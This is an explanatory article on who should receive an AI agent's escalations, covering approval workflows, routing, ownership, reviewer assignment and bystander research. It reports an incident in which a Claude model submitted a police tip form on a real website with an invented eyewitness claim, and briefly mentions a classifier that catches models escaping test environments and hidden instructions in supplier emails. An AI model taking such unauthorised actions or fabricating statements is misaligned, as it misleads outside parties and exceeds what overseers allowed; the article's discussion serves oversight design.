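# Who should receive an AI agent's escalations, and what happens when nobody owns them

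## What happens when an AI agent escalates a decision?

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, works through a task in several steps and acts on other systems as it goes. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists an agent's core components as a model that does the reasoning, tools (outside functions the agent can call to take an action) and written instructions on how to behave. A chatbot can draft a purchase order, but an agent with access to the ordering system can also send it to the supplier, and the company then owes the money.

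Companies that deploy AI agents hold some decisions back from them. An escalation is a decision that the agent passes to a person or another system instead of making it alone. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) defines the term more strictly. The decision must go to a higher authority, which may be a human, an agent with more permissions or an outside workflow, and the first agent resumes only when that authority responds. Tallam distinguishes escalation from two interruptions that don't require anyone to make a decision. A pause holds the agent until some condition resolves, and a deferral makes it wait for something elsewhere in the system, such as an unfinished security check on a device.

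*Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) describes escalations that start from rules requiring review of certain actions in advance, from an agent that is uncertain what its user meant, and from a coordinating program that detects something odd, such as mounting costs. In this design, an agent's own request goes first to the coordinating program, which decides whether to tell a human. Reviews can be frequent, averaging 9.3 per run in the prototype's supply-chain scenario, but a script approved every one, so the runs did not test how people would cope.

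### A 60,000 euro order on a Friday evening

Suppose a company's purchasing agent tries to place an order for 60,000 euros at 19:30 on a Friday. Orders of 50,000 euros or more need a manager's approval, and a request for approval expires after 600 seconds. The threshold and time limit are sample settings from *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a design for building legal and company rules into the software that runs an agent. Besanson derives the approval rule from Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems. A company deploying the agent would choose its own settings with its lawyers and business teams.

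In the same sample file, escalations go to a group of two procurement managers who work Monday to Friday from 09:00 to 18:00, with an emergency on-call arrangement outside those hours. When the agent tries to place its order, both managers have been off duty for an hour and a half.

A check triggers the escalation before the purchase order can be sent. Besanson's version tests whether the agent is calling the function that creates purchase orders and whether the amount is at least 50,000. The check is ordinary code with a time limit of five milliseconds. Besanson argues against using a second language model instead, because its answers would vary in the same way as the behaviour the check is meant to limit.

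When an escalation is triggered, some systems reuse an earlier answer instead of sending a message, so whoever gave that answer decides the new case without seeing it. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, the documentation for its agent-building kit, describes how a reviewer's approval of a tool can apply for the rest of the run. UiPath's *Escalations and Agent Memory* describes a preview feature that stores past escalations for three months and applies the stored resolution when a sufficiently similar question comes up.

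If a new decision is needed, the run stops with the order unsent. The wait may be long, so the software saves the agent's state. With OpenAI's kit, a developer can write the paused run to a database, shut the process down and resume the run later. Because a paused run uses few resources, a forgotten one can go unnoticed.

The manager then needs enough information to decide. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends providing a description of the action, the agent's reasoning, an assessment of the impact and the history of the run so far. For the Friday order, the manager would see the supplier and the amount, why the agent chose this supplier, how the order affects the budget, and which checks the agent has already run. A companion page, AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*,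 warns that review becomes a formality if the reviewer sees only the proposed action. It also advises linking to the full record from the notification rather than including it there, because the notification is too small to hold the record and may reach people who have not signed in.

Routing determines who receives an escalation. In Besanson's design, a component called the Escalation Router sends the request to the group named in the triggered rule. Notification is a separate job that has received a good deal of engineering work. Twilio's *Introducing A2H* (2026) presents a protocol in which the agent gives its message to a gateway, which chooses a channel such as text message, email or voice call and switches to another if one fails. This helps when a text doesn't arrive, but not when the message is addressed to the wrong recipient.

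Next, a recipient acknowledges the request to show that they have taken it on, and then, ideally, makes the decision. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*, the documentation of a widely used agent framework, lists four responses for the reviewer: approve the action, edit it, reject it with feedback, or reply directly if the agent only had a question. Edits need care because they can require a second approval. Besanson sends an edited order back through the original check, so a manager who changes the delivery terms but leaves the price at 60,000 euros would trigger the approval rule again.

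After an approval, the run continues from the saved point, and after a rejection, the agent looks for another plan. If nobody responds within 600 seconds, Besanson's software treats the order as denied and ends the run. This is one of several possible ways to handle a missing response.

Even a decision made in time can fail to take effect. LangChain warns that when an agent resumes after a conditional pause, the software checks the condition again. If the condition is no longer met, the software ignores the reviewer's answer and the action goes ahead, even if the reviewer rejected it. For example, if a rule requires approval only outside office hours, an action paused over the weekend would go ahead despite a rejection on Monday morning.

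### Notices, questions, approval requests and handovers

Agents send people several kinds of message and wait for an answer to only some of them. Twilio's protocol labels each kind separately, and other developers divide them the same way.

| Message | What the agent does meanwhile | What it needs back | In the purchasing case | Twilio's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Carries on | Nothing | A 400 euro order for paper has gone out | INFORM |
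| Question | Waits | A fact or a preference | Which department's budget should pay? | COLLECT |
| Approval request | Waits | A yes or no to one specific action | The 60,000 euro order | AUTHORIZE |
| Full handover | Gives up the task | Someone to take over the work | The supplier disputes the contract | ESCALATE |

Twilio uses "escalate" only for the handover. In Tallam's sense, an approval request is also an escalation, because someone else now makes the decision even though the agent keeps the task. A notice is not an escalation, because the agent has already decided. LangChain uses a similar set (notify, question and review) for agents that run in the background.

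The recipient may not be able to tell a notice from an approval request, because on a phone both are a line of text. In Twilio's sample request, a customer named Alice gets a text message about a $450 flight. The request expires after 300 seconds, but that limit is in a separate data field and not in the text Alice would read, so she could reasonably reply after it has expired.

### Recipient, reviewer and owner

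The recipient of an escalation is whoever the system sends it to, whether or not they have to act on it. The reviewer examines the request and gives a verdict. The owner is the one named person who must ensure that a decision is made, and who has the authority to make it or get it made. In a small company, all three may be the same person. In the Friday case, the recipients are the two procurement managers, the reviewer is whichever of them opens the request, and the owner could be the head of purchasing, who would hear of the order only if it got stuck. There may also be no owner, since the sample file doesn't require one for an individual request.

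*An Agent-Human Interaction Overlay for Task Protocols* (Okutomi, 2026), a discussion document by a single engineer, separates the participant who is responsible from the actor who sends the reply. If a manager's assistant presses the approve button, the assistant is the actor, but the manager can still be the responsible participant. Under the draft, someone who accepts an assignment and then delegates it also remains responsible. Okutomi's reason for recording the two roles separately is that people reply late, reply twice, correct themselves, delegate or become unreachable, and a record that treats all this as a single function call hides who was responsible.

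Older software for assigning work to people already tracks some of the stages between sending a request and settling it. In the scheme IBM (2025) documents, a task starts with several potential owners. When one of them claims it, they become the actual owner and the task is reserved. The task becomes "in progress" when work starts and "completed" only when the work is finished successfully. The actual owner can also release the task, making it available to the whole group again. PagerDuty, a service that alerts on-call engineers, defines an acknowledged incident as one that somebody is working on but has not yet resolved.

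In PagerDuty, acknowledging an alert claims ownership of it, stops it from escalating to the next person, and pauses notifications until a separate acknowledgement timeout runs out. In the Friday order example, the on-call manager is in a restaurant at 19:32 when she taps "acknowledge", meaning to read the request at home. At 19:40 the request expires undecided. If the acknowledgement timeout is longer than those eight minutes, nobody else hears about the order before the request expires.

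IBM and PagerDuty both use "owner" to mean the person who picked up the work. This is a weaker sense of ownership than the one above, because claiming a task does not give anyone the authority to spend 60,000 euros.

### Pausing is standard, choosing the person is not

Stopping an agent for approval is now a routine software function. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes a fixed cycle in which the run records the pending action, returns a state that the developer can resume, and continues after a decision. AG-UI's *Interrupts* adds the same kind of stop to a protocol that connects agents to user-facing applications. Oracle's *Interrupts & human-in-the-loop* uses the example of a purchasing agent instructed to request approval before it submits any order.

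Most of this documentation leaves it to the developer to supply the person who decides. OpenAI's cycle has "your application" approve or reject the pending items, and the short sample program beside it approves all of them automatically in a loop. The loop is a placeholder, but a developer who copied it would have a working approval step with no human in it. Oracle's agent saves its state and exits, and the developer's application has to find the human. LangChain leaves it to the developer to present the action to a reviewer, and in its newer mode an interrupt that nobody answers stays pending. For some agents on Amazon's Bedrock platform, AWS leaves the approval screen, the timeout and the backup to the calling application.

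UiPath goes further than the others by letting the developer enter a specific user in the organisation as the recipient in its set-up panel. But the developer does this while building the agent, perhaps months before it escalates a decision.

It is hard to blame the vendors for this, because a general-purpose toolkit has no access to a company's organisation chart or its rules on who may approve what. As a result, the software can require a human to approve large orders when nobody has decided which human. Common standards do not fill the gap either. In August 2026, Luo and Leon-Garcia knew of no commonly adopted protocol for how a run pauses, what the reviewer sees, how the system represents the decision and how the run resumes. Liang, Cui and colleagues (2026) argue in *A2H* that agents have no standard way to discover, address and interact with people across messaging platforms. They propose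 a protocol for this, which has the same name as Twilio's.

### Where the Friday order can fail

The approval request can fail at several points. Most of these failures look the same to the agent, which gets no decision for ten minutes, but they need different fixes.

- The request goes to the wrong person. The emergency phone may be with an IT engineer that weekend, who can read the request perfectly well and has no power to approve it.
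- Several people get it. Both managers see the alert, each sees that the other has it too, and neither opens it.
- Nobody gets it. One manager left the company in spring, the other is on leave, and the group address still accepts mail.
- The right manager gets it behind other requests. Besanson's sample settings assume six minutes per review on average, so with one manager on call, a single earlier request that she has only just begun would typically push the Friday order past its ten-minute limit.
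- The right manager gets it, has nothing else to do, and does not reply. Her phone is on silent, or she acknowledged the request at 19:32 and forgot about it.

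## Who should receive an escalation?

In the Friday case, the software sends the 60,000 euro order to two procurement managers because somebody listed them in a settings file. A company can use four tests to check whether they are the right people. They need the authority to make this decision, enough knowledge to make it well, and time to make it before the request expires. They should also be independent, with nothing to gain from either answer and no part in the problem under review.

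Hardly anyone passes all four tests. The warehouse planner who gave the agent its task knows why the company needs the goods but cannot approve 60,000 euros. The head of purchasing can approve the order but is at dinner. The company lawyer could spot a bad contract term but does not know whether the price is fair. Usually the best a company can do is pick someone with the authority to approve the request and make up for what that person lacks, for example by sending the planner's reasons with it.

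A reviewer also needs software that enforces their rejections. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes advisory reviews from reviews that can stop the agent. With an advisory review, the system can record a rejection and still let the action run. A company can test which kind it has by having the agent propose a harmless action, rejecting it, and checking whether it runs anyway.

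Even among qualified people, the choice of recipient affects the answer. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had language models play three reviewers and label the same 125 actions by coding agents, such as installing a package or deploying to a staging server. The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 actions safe, while the "cautious" one called 45 safe. Overall agreement was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Real colleagues reviewing ordinary work may agree more often, since these reviewers were simulated and Turan deliberately chose many hard cases. Still, a company that sends requests to whoever is free should expect some decisions to depend on who is on shift, unless it writes down how much risk it accepts.

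### Users, system administrators and experts

The user who set the task is the natural person to ask about what they want. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, gives the example of an assistant that is told to clean up a desktop and deletes all the files. Only the user could have explained what "clean up" meant. Some developers already send such decisions to users. *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of how developers handle the risks of agents, describes one agent that asked for confirmation before deleting a policy, and another that let users change a customer-support plan they were unhappy with.

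Users are a poor choice when the action affects something that isn't theirs. Suppose a sales analyst asks an agent to speed up a slow report, and the agent proposes deleting old records from a database that payroll also uses. The analyst wants a fast report and may well say yes. The database administrator knows that payroll needs the records and has the authority to refuse. The agent may need the analyst to say which years the report must cover and the administrator to permit any deletion. By the same reasoning, the procurement managers belong on Friday's list because they are in charge of the purchasing budget.

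Someone has to own the escalation and make sure that the database administrator answers it. Being in charge of the database does not make the administrator that owner.

Other decisions depend on specialist knowledge. *AURA* (2025), a framework for scoring the risks of an agent's actions, includes sample rules that send legal risks to the legal team, cyber risks to technical staff and high risks to management. A serious data leak is both a cyber risk and a high risk, so it would go to both technical staff and management, and the router needs a rule for which of them decides. A reasonable arrangement is for the expert to advise and the manager to decide. A lawyer can tell the manager that a contract clause is unlawful, but seldom has the authority to commit the purchasing budget.

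### Duty operators and AI reviewers

Companies keep someone on duty so that there is always an answer, but that person may know nothing about the matter. Escalating to whoever is on duty suits urgent decisions with a cautious response that anyone can carry out, such as holding an order, blocking a payment or withdrawing the agent's access. The IT engineer with the emergency phone on Friday could hold the order until a manager was back. Some orders do harm if they are delayed, and for those the engineer needs the number of someone who can approve them.

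Another AI model can review requests within seconds at any hour. It is safest to let it stop actions but not approve them, like the duty engineer. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has built a similar system for its own tests. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks for a model aggressively probing or escaping its test environment, or unexpectedly obtaining internet access. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. A false alarm there means losing a test run, but one in a hospital or payments system could do much more harm.

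An AI reviewer that can also clear cases needs to be good, because nobody else sees what it clears. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, tested a system modelled on how a nurse passes a difficult case to a doctor and then to a specialist. Language models at three levels review a medical question, and each level can pass the case up. The level above can also refuse the case and send it back with feedback. When the researchers removed one level at a time, removing the first lowered safety scores the most. Putting the more advanced models in the first levels improved performance by over 2% compared with worse allocations. This counts against trying to save money by putting a cheap model first and keeping the best one for the hard cases.

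The same system often asked for human review even when its models were confident. When they reported confidence above 0.90 and still asked for review, most were cases they had rated as high or critical risk. A rule that escalates only when the model is unsure would miss these cases. In a separate study with clinicians, expert feedback raised the system's accuracy at medical triage (deciding how urgently a patient needs care) from 40% to 60%. These were 2025 models answering test questions, so the results can guide how to arrange reviewers but are weak evidence of how well current models would review an agent's actions.

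Jarmak recommends sending each kind of check to the simplest mechanism that can perform it. Ordinary code can handle many checks, such as whether an order exceeds 50,000 euros. A model might judge whether a supplier's explanation for a price rise makes sense, and a manager would decide whether the company wants to depend on that supplier.

An AI reviewer's independence is doubtful if the reviewer resembles the agent it reviews. Two copies of the same model are likely to share blind spots, and an instruction hidden in a supplier's email could mislead both if both read it. Even if a model were as accurate as human approvers, that would not give it the authority to spend the company's money.

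### Whose answer counts for the model

The agent's model also has rules about whose instructions to follow, so an answer from someone without enough authority may not count. OpenAI's 2025 *Model Spec* ranks instructions from most to least authoritative: fixed "root" rules, OpenAI's adjustable system rules, the developer's instructions, the user's instructions, and guidelines that context can override. If a developer has told the agent that orders of 50,000 euros or more need a manager's approval, the user cannot waive that requirement by replying "go ahead".

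Text that reaches the model through a tool has no authority in this scheme unless a higher-ranking instruction grants it. If the procurement manager emails "approved" and the agent reads the reply with its mail tool, the model should by default treat the reply as information, not permission. The same applies to a reviewing model's verdict that arrives as a tool's output. A developer who wants either answer to count as permission has to say so in the agent's instructions and make sure that nobody can forge it.

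OpenAI also notes that a model built into another company's application cannot detect whether there is a user separate from the developer. A question addressed to "the user" during an unattended overnight run may therefore reach nobody. The developer knows whether anyone will be there to answer, so the developer should specify who receives escalations.

Under the 2025 version, the model should default to inaction if two root rules conflict. Developers and users can't resolve the conflict because they can't override root rules, but the model can still tell them why it stopped work.

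OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company writes the Spec and sets boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. The new version updates the account of which instructions apply and how to settle conflicts. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice, so the older ranking is probably still a fair guide.

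None of this encourages a model to choose its own recipient for the public good. Before the October update, OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* explained that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one it wants models to pursue autonomously. It wants them to follow the chain of command, even when some people disagree with the result in a particular case. The company reasons that training models to obey instructions selectively, based on its view of what is good for society, would make OpenAI a judge of morality on a very broad scale. The drawback is that somebody else has to provide a way to raise concerns about the people giving the instructions.

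### When the user or the manager is the problem

Suppose the warehouse planner tells the agent to split the 60,000 euro order into two orders of 30,000, so that neither needs approval. The agent can escalate to the procurement manager, whose approval the split avoids, but should not ask the planner whether the split is all right. If the manager part-owns the supplier, however, the manager is not a suitable recipient either, because they would gain personally from approving the request.

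A company can handle some of these cases in advance with a rule that escalations can't go to whoever asked for the action, anyone the concern is about, or anyone with a declared interest in the outcome. The rule has to cover backups too. If the manager doesn't answer and the request goes to a deputy whose bonus the manager decides, the conflict of interest remains.

That leaves an independent office, such as internal audit or compliance. It will know less about purchasing than the manager does, so it needs the record of what happened. The agent should hold the order and report what it saw in terms the office can check, such as "Two orders to the same supplier, four minutes apart, together above the approval limit." It should not accuse anyone, because it has only some of the facts and there may be an innocent explanation, such as the goods being for two warehouses with separate budgets.

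The office also needs a mandate that covers AI agents. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) finds a gap in the mandates of US government programmes that look for threats from inside an organisation. The programmes date from a time when only humans could be insiders, and some define an insider as "personnel". Their staff may have procedures for an employee who misuses access but none for a model that does the same. A company could usefully check whether its own compliance office can open a case about an agent or accept one from an agent.

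Finally, the action has to wait while the office reviews it. If the order goes out on Friday and the office reads the report on Monday, the review can only establish what went wrong. Francesca Gomez's 2025 escalation channel for AI models combined the two requirements, a guaranteed pause and an independent review.

An escalation may need to go to an outside body, such as a regulator or the police, when the law requires a report or when the company's own leadership is the problem. An outside body is the most independent recipient but usually knows the least about the case. It can enforce the law but has no say in which supplier the company should prefer. A named person at the company should usually make the report, because the outside body will want someone who can answer questions and vouch for the facts.

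### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, sent a homicide tip to the Philadelphia police, who had not agreed to receive messages from it. Anthropic had asked the model to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages, one of which was about an unsolved murder and contained a police tip form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the model's message, which included the words "I recall seeing someone matching the description", although the website contained no description of the perpetrator.

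According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police said they learned of the tip only when Anthropic notified them in October. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Submitting the form was the action that somebody should have reviewed. It was not an escalation, because the model had no decision to pass on. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) puts such cases in a category for sensitive forms that Claude submitted on real websites when it should not have. The list of agent failures in *AgentDoG2* (2026) has a broader category for messages sent to unauthorised external recipients or to the wrong channel.

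An escalation channel would probably not have prevented the tip either. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic had barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, entering personal details, buying anything and making destructive submissions. But in the words of the company's report, "the instructions did not rule out form submissions". Nothing in them told the model to stop and ask before submitting the form. The gap was in the rules for when to escalate, and choosing a better recipient would not have fixed it.

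The case does show what can happen to messages sent to a recipient who never agreed to the role. The police had no arrangement with Anthropic for recognising or answering messages from its models. Treating the tip as spam was right here, but a true warning from an agent could also be treated as spam. The agent might then record that it had informed the authorities when no officer had read the warning. The police also had to search their records for an unsolicited message on a site meant for information about real victims.

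A company that expects its agents to report matters to an outside body should first agree on the arrangements with that body, including which address to use, how the body can verify the sender and which employee it can call. Without such an agreement, the agent should report to someone inside the company who can decide whether to pass the report on.

### Matching decisions to recipients

The ratings below describe typical cases. In a small firm, one person may hold several of these roles, which makes independence the hardest of the four tests to meet.

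| Recipient | Authority | Knowledge | Availability | Independence | Suitable decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User who set the task | Over their own task | Knows what they want | Good while they are watching | Low | Preferences and unclear instructions |
| Person in charge of the affected system or budget | Over that system or budget | Knows what depends on it | Working hours, or on call | Usually independent of the user | Spending, deletions, changes to shared data |
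| Subject expert | Often advisory | High within the subject | Scarce | Varies | Legal, medical or technical judgements |
| Duty operator | To stop, seldom to approve | Low | High | Varies | Urgent holds |
| AI reviewer | Whatever the developer delegates | Depends on the task | Very high | Doubtful if it resembles the agent | First checks on routine cases |
| Independent office | To pause and investigate, if its mandate covers agents | Low at first | Working hours | High within the company | Concerns about a user or manager |
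| Outside body | To enforce the law | Low at first | Often slow | Highest | Reports the law requires, concerns about the company itself |

### Calculating who should get each case

These rules often leave several eligible people. Two procurement managers may both have the authority to approve an order, while one knows the supplier better and the other has more time. A family of methods called learning to defer chooses between them. For each case, the system estimates each candidate's expected loss, which is the chance of each mistake multiplied by the harm it would do, and sends the case to the candidate with the lowest. The model itself can be a candidate, in which case the system defers to a person only when that person is likely to do better.

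The calculation changes when people can handle only a limited number of cases. Suppose two managers, Ana and Ben, each have time for one case, and the expected losses are as follows.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Case A | 10 | 40 |
| Case B | 20 | 30 |

If a wrong decision costs 1,000 euros, Ana's expected loss of 10 euros on case A means she has a 1% chance of getting it wrong, and Ben's expected loss of 40 euros means he has a 4% chance. Ana is better at both cases, so with unlimited time she would take both, for a total expected loss of 30 euros.

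Now suppose Ana can take only one case and case B arrives first. A first-come, first-served router gives it to Ana, because her 20 is less than Ben's 30. When case A arrives, only Ben is left, at 40, so the total is 60. The best assignment gives case A to Ana and case B to Ben, for a total of 40. Moving case B to Ben adds 10, but moving case A to Ana saves 30. The assignment should depend on how much each case gains from having Ana, not on whether she is the better reviewer for the case that arrives first.

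The calculation must include only people who have authority over the case and are independent of it. If Ana had asked for the action in case A, she could not review it, however low her expected loss. Ben would have to take case A and Ana case B, which would raise the total expected loss by 20, to 60.

The router also has to allow for cases that haven't arrived yet. It can collect requests and assign them together, but it can't wait long because the Friday order expires after ten minutes. Or it can keep Ana free if past records suggest a case like A is likely to arrive soon. If no such case arrives, Ben has handled case B at a cost of 30 while Ana, who could have handled it at a cost of 20, had nothing to do.

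Alves and colleagues (2024) developed DeCCaF, a capacity-limited form of learning to defer. According to Turan, DeCCaF accounts for the costs of different mistakes and each expert's workload limit, but treats an expert's error rate as fixed. A related method, FALCON, drops that assumption and models experts who tire as they work. Turan's 2026 system applies both ideas to approvals for AI agents, but it only decides which actions to escalate and does not choose between reviewers.

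All these methods need numbers that a company may not have. Somebody has to decide how bad each mistake would be. Turan counts wrongly allowing a forbidden action as 50 times worse than an unnecessary escalation, and acknowledges that a less extreme ratio would change the best policy. The company also needs to know how often each reviewer is wrong. It can build up that record when payments later turn out to be fraudulent, because it then learns who judged them correctly. But whether it was wise to depend on one supplier may stay a matter of opinion for years. For such decisions, a precise loss of 20 or 30 would be mostly guesswork, and a simple rule based on role is easier to defend.

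### What Meta learned from suggesting reviewers

Meta has tested calculated routing on a large scale, with human engineers and no AI agents. An engineer who changes Meta's code needs a colleague to review the change. Software suggests reviewers, and the engineer can pick one or enter another name. Rigby, Rogers and colleagues (2023) report randomised trials of new versions of this software in *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation*.

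Meta's first system for suggesting code reviewers relied heavily on who had edited the code before, so it kept suggesting people who had since moved to other projects. The replacement used a wider range of past behaviour. The most useful signal was how long a candidate had spent looking at the author's changes in the previous 90 days, with a weight of 34%, followed by the number of reviews the candidate had been assigned, at 31%. Having edited the files counted for only 5%. An agent's router that relied on an old list of who built what would probably make the same mistake as the first system.

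In the first trial, on 82,000 code changes, one of the top three suggested reviewers went on to review the change 73% of the time, up from 59%. The trial counted a suggestion as accurate if that person then commented or acted on the change, so it didn't measure whether they were the best reviewer. Authors clicked a suggestion on 27% more changes, partly because the software produced suggestions for 9% more changes. Among changes with suggestions, the share with a click rose from about 17% to 20%. Speed may also have helped, because the new version cut the minimum wait for the slowest tenth of suggestions from 4.4 seconds to 0.3, so more authors saw the names before choosing a reviewer. Reviews did not finish measurably sooner.

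The second trial, with 28,000 authors, tried to spread the work. The software divided each candidate's expertise score by e^(0.1 × workload), where workload increased with the time they had spent reviewing in the past seven days. In an invented example, an expert with a score of 12 and a workload of 5 drops to about 7.3, behind an idle colleague with a score of 8. To limit the damage from bad suggestions, the software reordered only the five best candidates, and the author still chose the reviewer.

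Authors often passed over the reviewers the new ranking put first, picking the top suggestion on 20% of changes, down from 30% under the old ranking. The total number of clicks on suggestions did not change significantly. Rigby and colleagues explain that when the software ranked an unsuitable reviewer first because that person was free, the author chose someone more experienced from further down the list. When the less busy candidate was reasonably qualified, authors accepted the suggestion. The workload of top-ranked reviewers fell by 18%, and Meta adopted the new version.

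Simulations on past reviews had predicted a much larger fall of 73%. They couldn't account for authors rejecting the suggestions, and a company that tests a router only on its old records can expect to overestimate the effect too. Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Rigby and colleagues report that Microsoft shortened reviews by 14% to 21% with a system that considered workload, whereas Ericsson examined 47 changes by hand, found no benefit and dropped the idea. Meta's second trial did not shorten reviews either, but a third did, by naming an individual when the author had asked only a team.

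Authors at Meta corrected the router because they knew their colleagues and could see four other names. An AI agent that automatically sends each request to the first name on the list doesn't make that correction. Its router should remove everyone who lacks the authority, knowledge or independence for the decision before checking who is free. Recipients also need an easy way to return a misdirected request, since the manager who opens it on a Friday evening may be the first to notice the mistake.

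## Why do requests sent to a group go unanswered?

A request can reach the right people and still get no answer. In the Friday case, each of the two procurement managers may leave the order to the other. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, people's tendency to do less when others could also act.

Experiments have found that a person in a group is less likely to respond than a person asked alone. But a group of five has five people who might respond, and in some of the best-known experiments, the person asking was no worse off with a group.

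### The seizure experiment

Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, had New York students discuss college life over an intercom, each alone in a small room. The other voices were recordings. One recorded speaker mentioned being prone to seizures, and on a second turn became incoherent, begged for help and began to choke. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student could not tell what the other listeners were doing. An assistant waited down the hall, and the researchers timed how long the student took to leave the room.

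Some students believed that they alone could hear the victim, while others believed that one or four more people were listening.

| Listeners, including the student | Students tested | Went for help before the victim's voice cut out | Time taken | Chance that at least one listener would have gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| 2 | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| 5 | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

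The last column uses Darley and Latané's formula for imaginary groups. If the probability that each of five listeners doesn't go for help is 0.69, the probability that none of them goes is 0.69⁵, or about 16%, which leaves an 84% chance that at least one does. So by the time the voice cut out, after about two minutes, the chance that somebody had gone for help was about the same with five listeners as with one.

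Help came more slowly in larger groups. Darley and Latané calculated that 45 seconds into the seizure, a victim with one listener had about a 50% chance of having been helped, while a victim with five listeners had no chance. A delay like that does little harm to a request that stays open all day, but a request that expires in minutes can lapse before anyone answers it.

The students who stayed in their rooms were concerned about the victim. Many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right, and the researchers thought they were still deciding whether to help. Students in the larger groups said the other listeners had not influenced them, so a company is unlikely to discover this problem by asking its staff.

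Later work has qualified the result. A 2011 meta-analysis by Peter Fischer and colleagues pooled decades of these experiments and found the effect overall, but a weaker one in dangerous emergencies. Richard Philpot, Marie Rosenkrantz Lindegaard and colleagues then studied security-camera footage of 219 real street disputes in Lancaster, Amsterdam and Cape Town. According to Lumen Learning's *Group Behavior*, bystanders intervened in almost every case, and intervention was more likely when more of them were present.

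The footage is consistent with the seizure experiment. It shows whether anyone stepped in, and a larger group can make that more likely even if each person in it is less likely to act. Bystanders in a street can also see the danger and watch one another. Two managers reading the same alert in different restaurants cannot see each other, so they are more like the students on the intercom.

### Requests by email and in chat rooms

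In 2002, Greg Barron and Eldad Yechiam tested whether people are less likely to answer an email sent to a group. Posing as a student, they asked 240 people at the Technion, an Israeli university, whether it had a biology faculty. They addressed each message to either one person or a group of five. The Tribune (2002) reported that half of the group recipients did not reply, compared with 36% of those addressed alone. Lone recipients were also twice as likely to send a "very helpful" answer, according to Hashout's *spamming wont get answer* (2007).

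Blair, Thompson and Wuensch (2005), in *Electronic Helping Behavior*, tested a wider range of group sizes. They sent 400 graduate students a message from a supposed fellow student who could not find the library's website. Each recipient saw a header, assigned at random, that listed one, two, 15 or 50 names. All the names except the recipient's own were invented. The reply rates were 38%, 33%, 14% and 14%, respectively.

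The difference between one recipient and two could easily be chance. In the seizure experiment too, students with one fellow listener were not significantly slower to respond than students who thought they were alone. But Blair and colleagues cite face-to-face studies in which a single extra person did reduce helping, so the evidence on pairs is mixed. Diffusion of responsibility may explain why the two procurement managers didn't answer, but there would be more reason to suspect it if the request had gone to 15 managers.

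The student still had a better chance of getting a reply by writing to more people. If recipients decide independently, the reply rates imply a 38% chance of at least one reply from one person, 55% from two and 90% from 15. But the student needed only one reply, and anybody who knew the web address could give it, whereas an approval must come from someone with the authority to grant it. Colleagues also tend to miss the same requests. For example, two managers who both finish work at 18:00 will both miss a request sent at 19:30.

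Addressing a message to one person does not always help. Lewis, Thompson and colleagues (2004) used the same four group sizes for a message asking people to fill in an online questionnaire, and found no difference in response rates. They attributed this to people assuming that a survey has gone to many others, whatever the header shows. A manager could assume the same about an automated approval request, even if she is the only recipient.

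Asking by name seems to work better when everyone can see who else is present. Patrick Markey reported in 2000 on requests for help in 400 online chat rooms, each with two to 19 other people. When the request went to the whole room, help took longer to arrive in fuller rooms. When it named one person, help took about as long in fuller rooms as in emptier ones. Blair and colleagues point out that Markey did not assign people to rooms at random, so fuller rooms may have been slower for other reasons, such as more conversation competing for attention.

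### The volunteer's dilemma

Sensible people can leave a request unanswered even when they all want it answered. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann described how this can happen in a 1985 model called the volunteer's dilemma.

Suppose N people receive a request. If anyone handles it, all N people gain a benefit b, and each person who handles it loses c, which is smaller than b. They all decide at the same time, without seeing one another's choices.

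A person who acts gets b − c for certain. A person who stays passive gets b unless the other N − 1 people all stay passive too. If each of them stays passive with probability p, they all do with probability p^(N−1), so the passive person gets b × (1 − p^(N−1)) on average.

If acting were the better choice, everyone would act, and then each person would do better to leave it to the rest. If staying passive were better, nobody would act, and then each would do better to step in. When everyone behaves alike, the only stable point is where the two choices are worth the same:

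b − c = b × (1 − p^(N−1))

This simplifies to p^(N−1) = c/b, so each person stays passive with probability p = (c/b)^(1/(N−1)). All N people stay passive with probability p^N = (c/b)^(N/(N−1)). The table shows the results when the burden of handling the request is a fifth of the benefit each person gets from having it handled.

| People asked | Chance that each stays passive | Chance that nobody acts | Chance that two or more act |
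|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | None |
| 2 | 20% | 4% | 64% |
| 5 | 67% | 13% | 53% |
| 10 | 84% | 17% | 51% |

Here, unlike in the email experiments, a larger group is more likely to leave a request unanswered, because each person becomes less likely to respond, and this outweighs the greater number of people who could. As the group grows, the chance of no response levels off at c/b, which is 20% in this case. Groups also waste effort, because about half the time two or more people do the same job.

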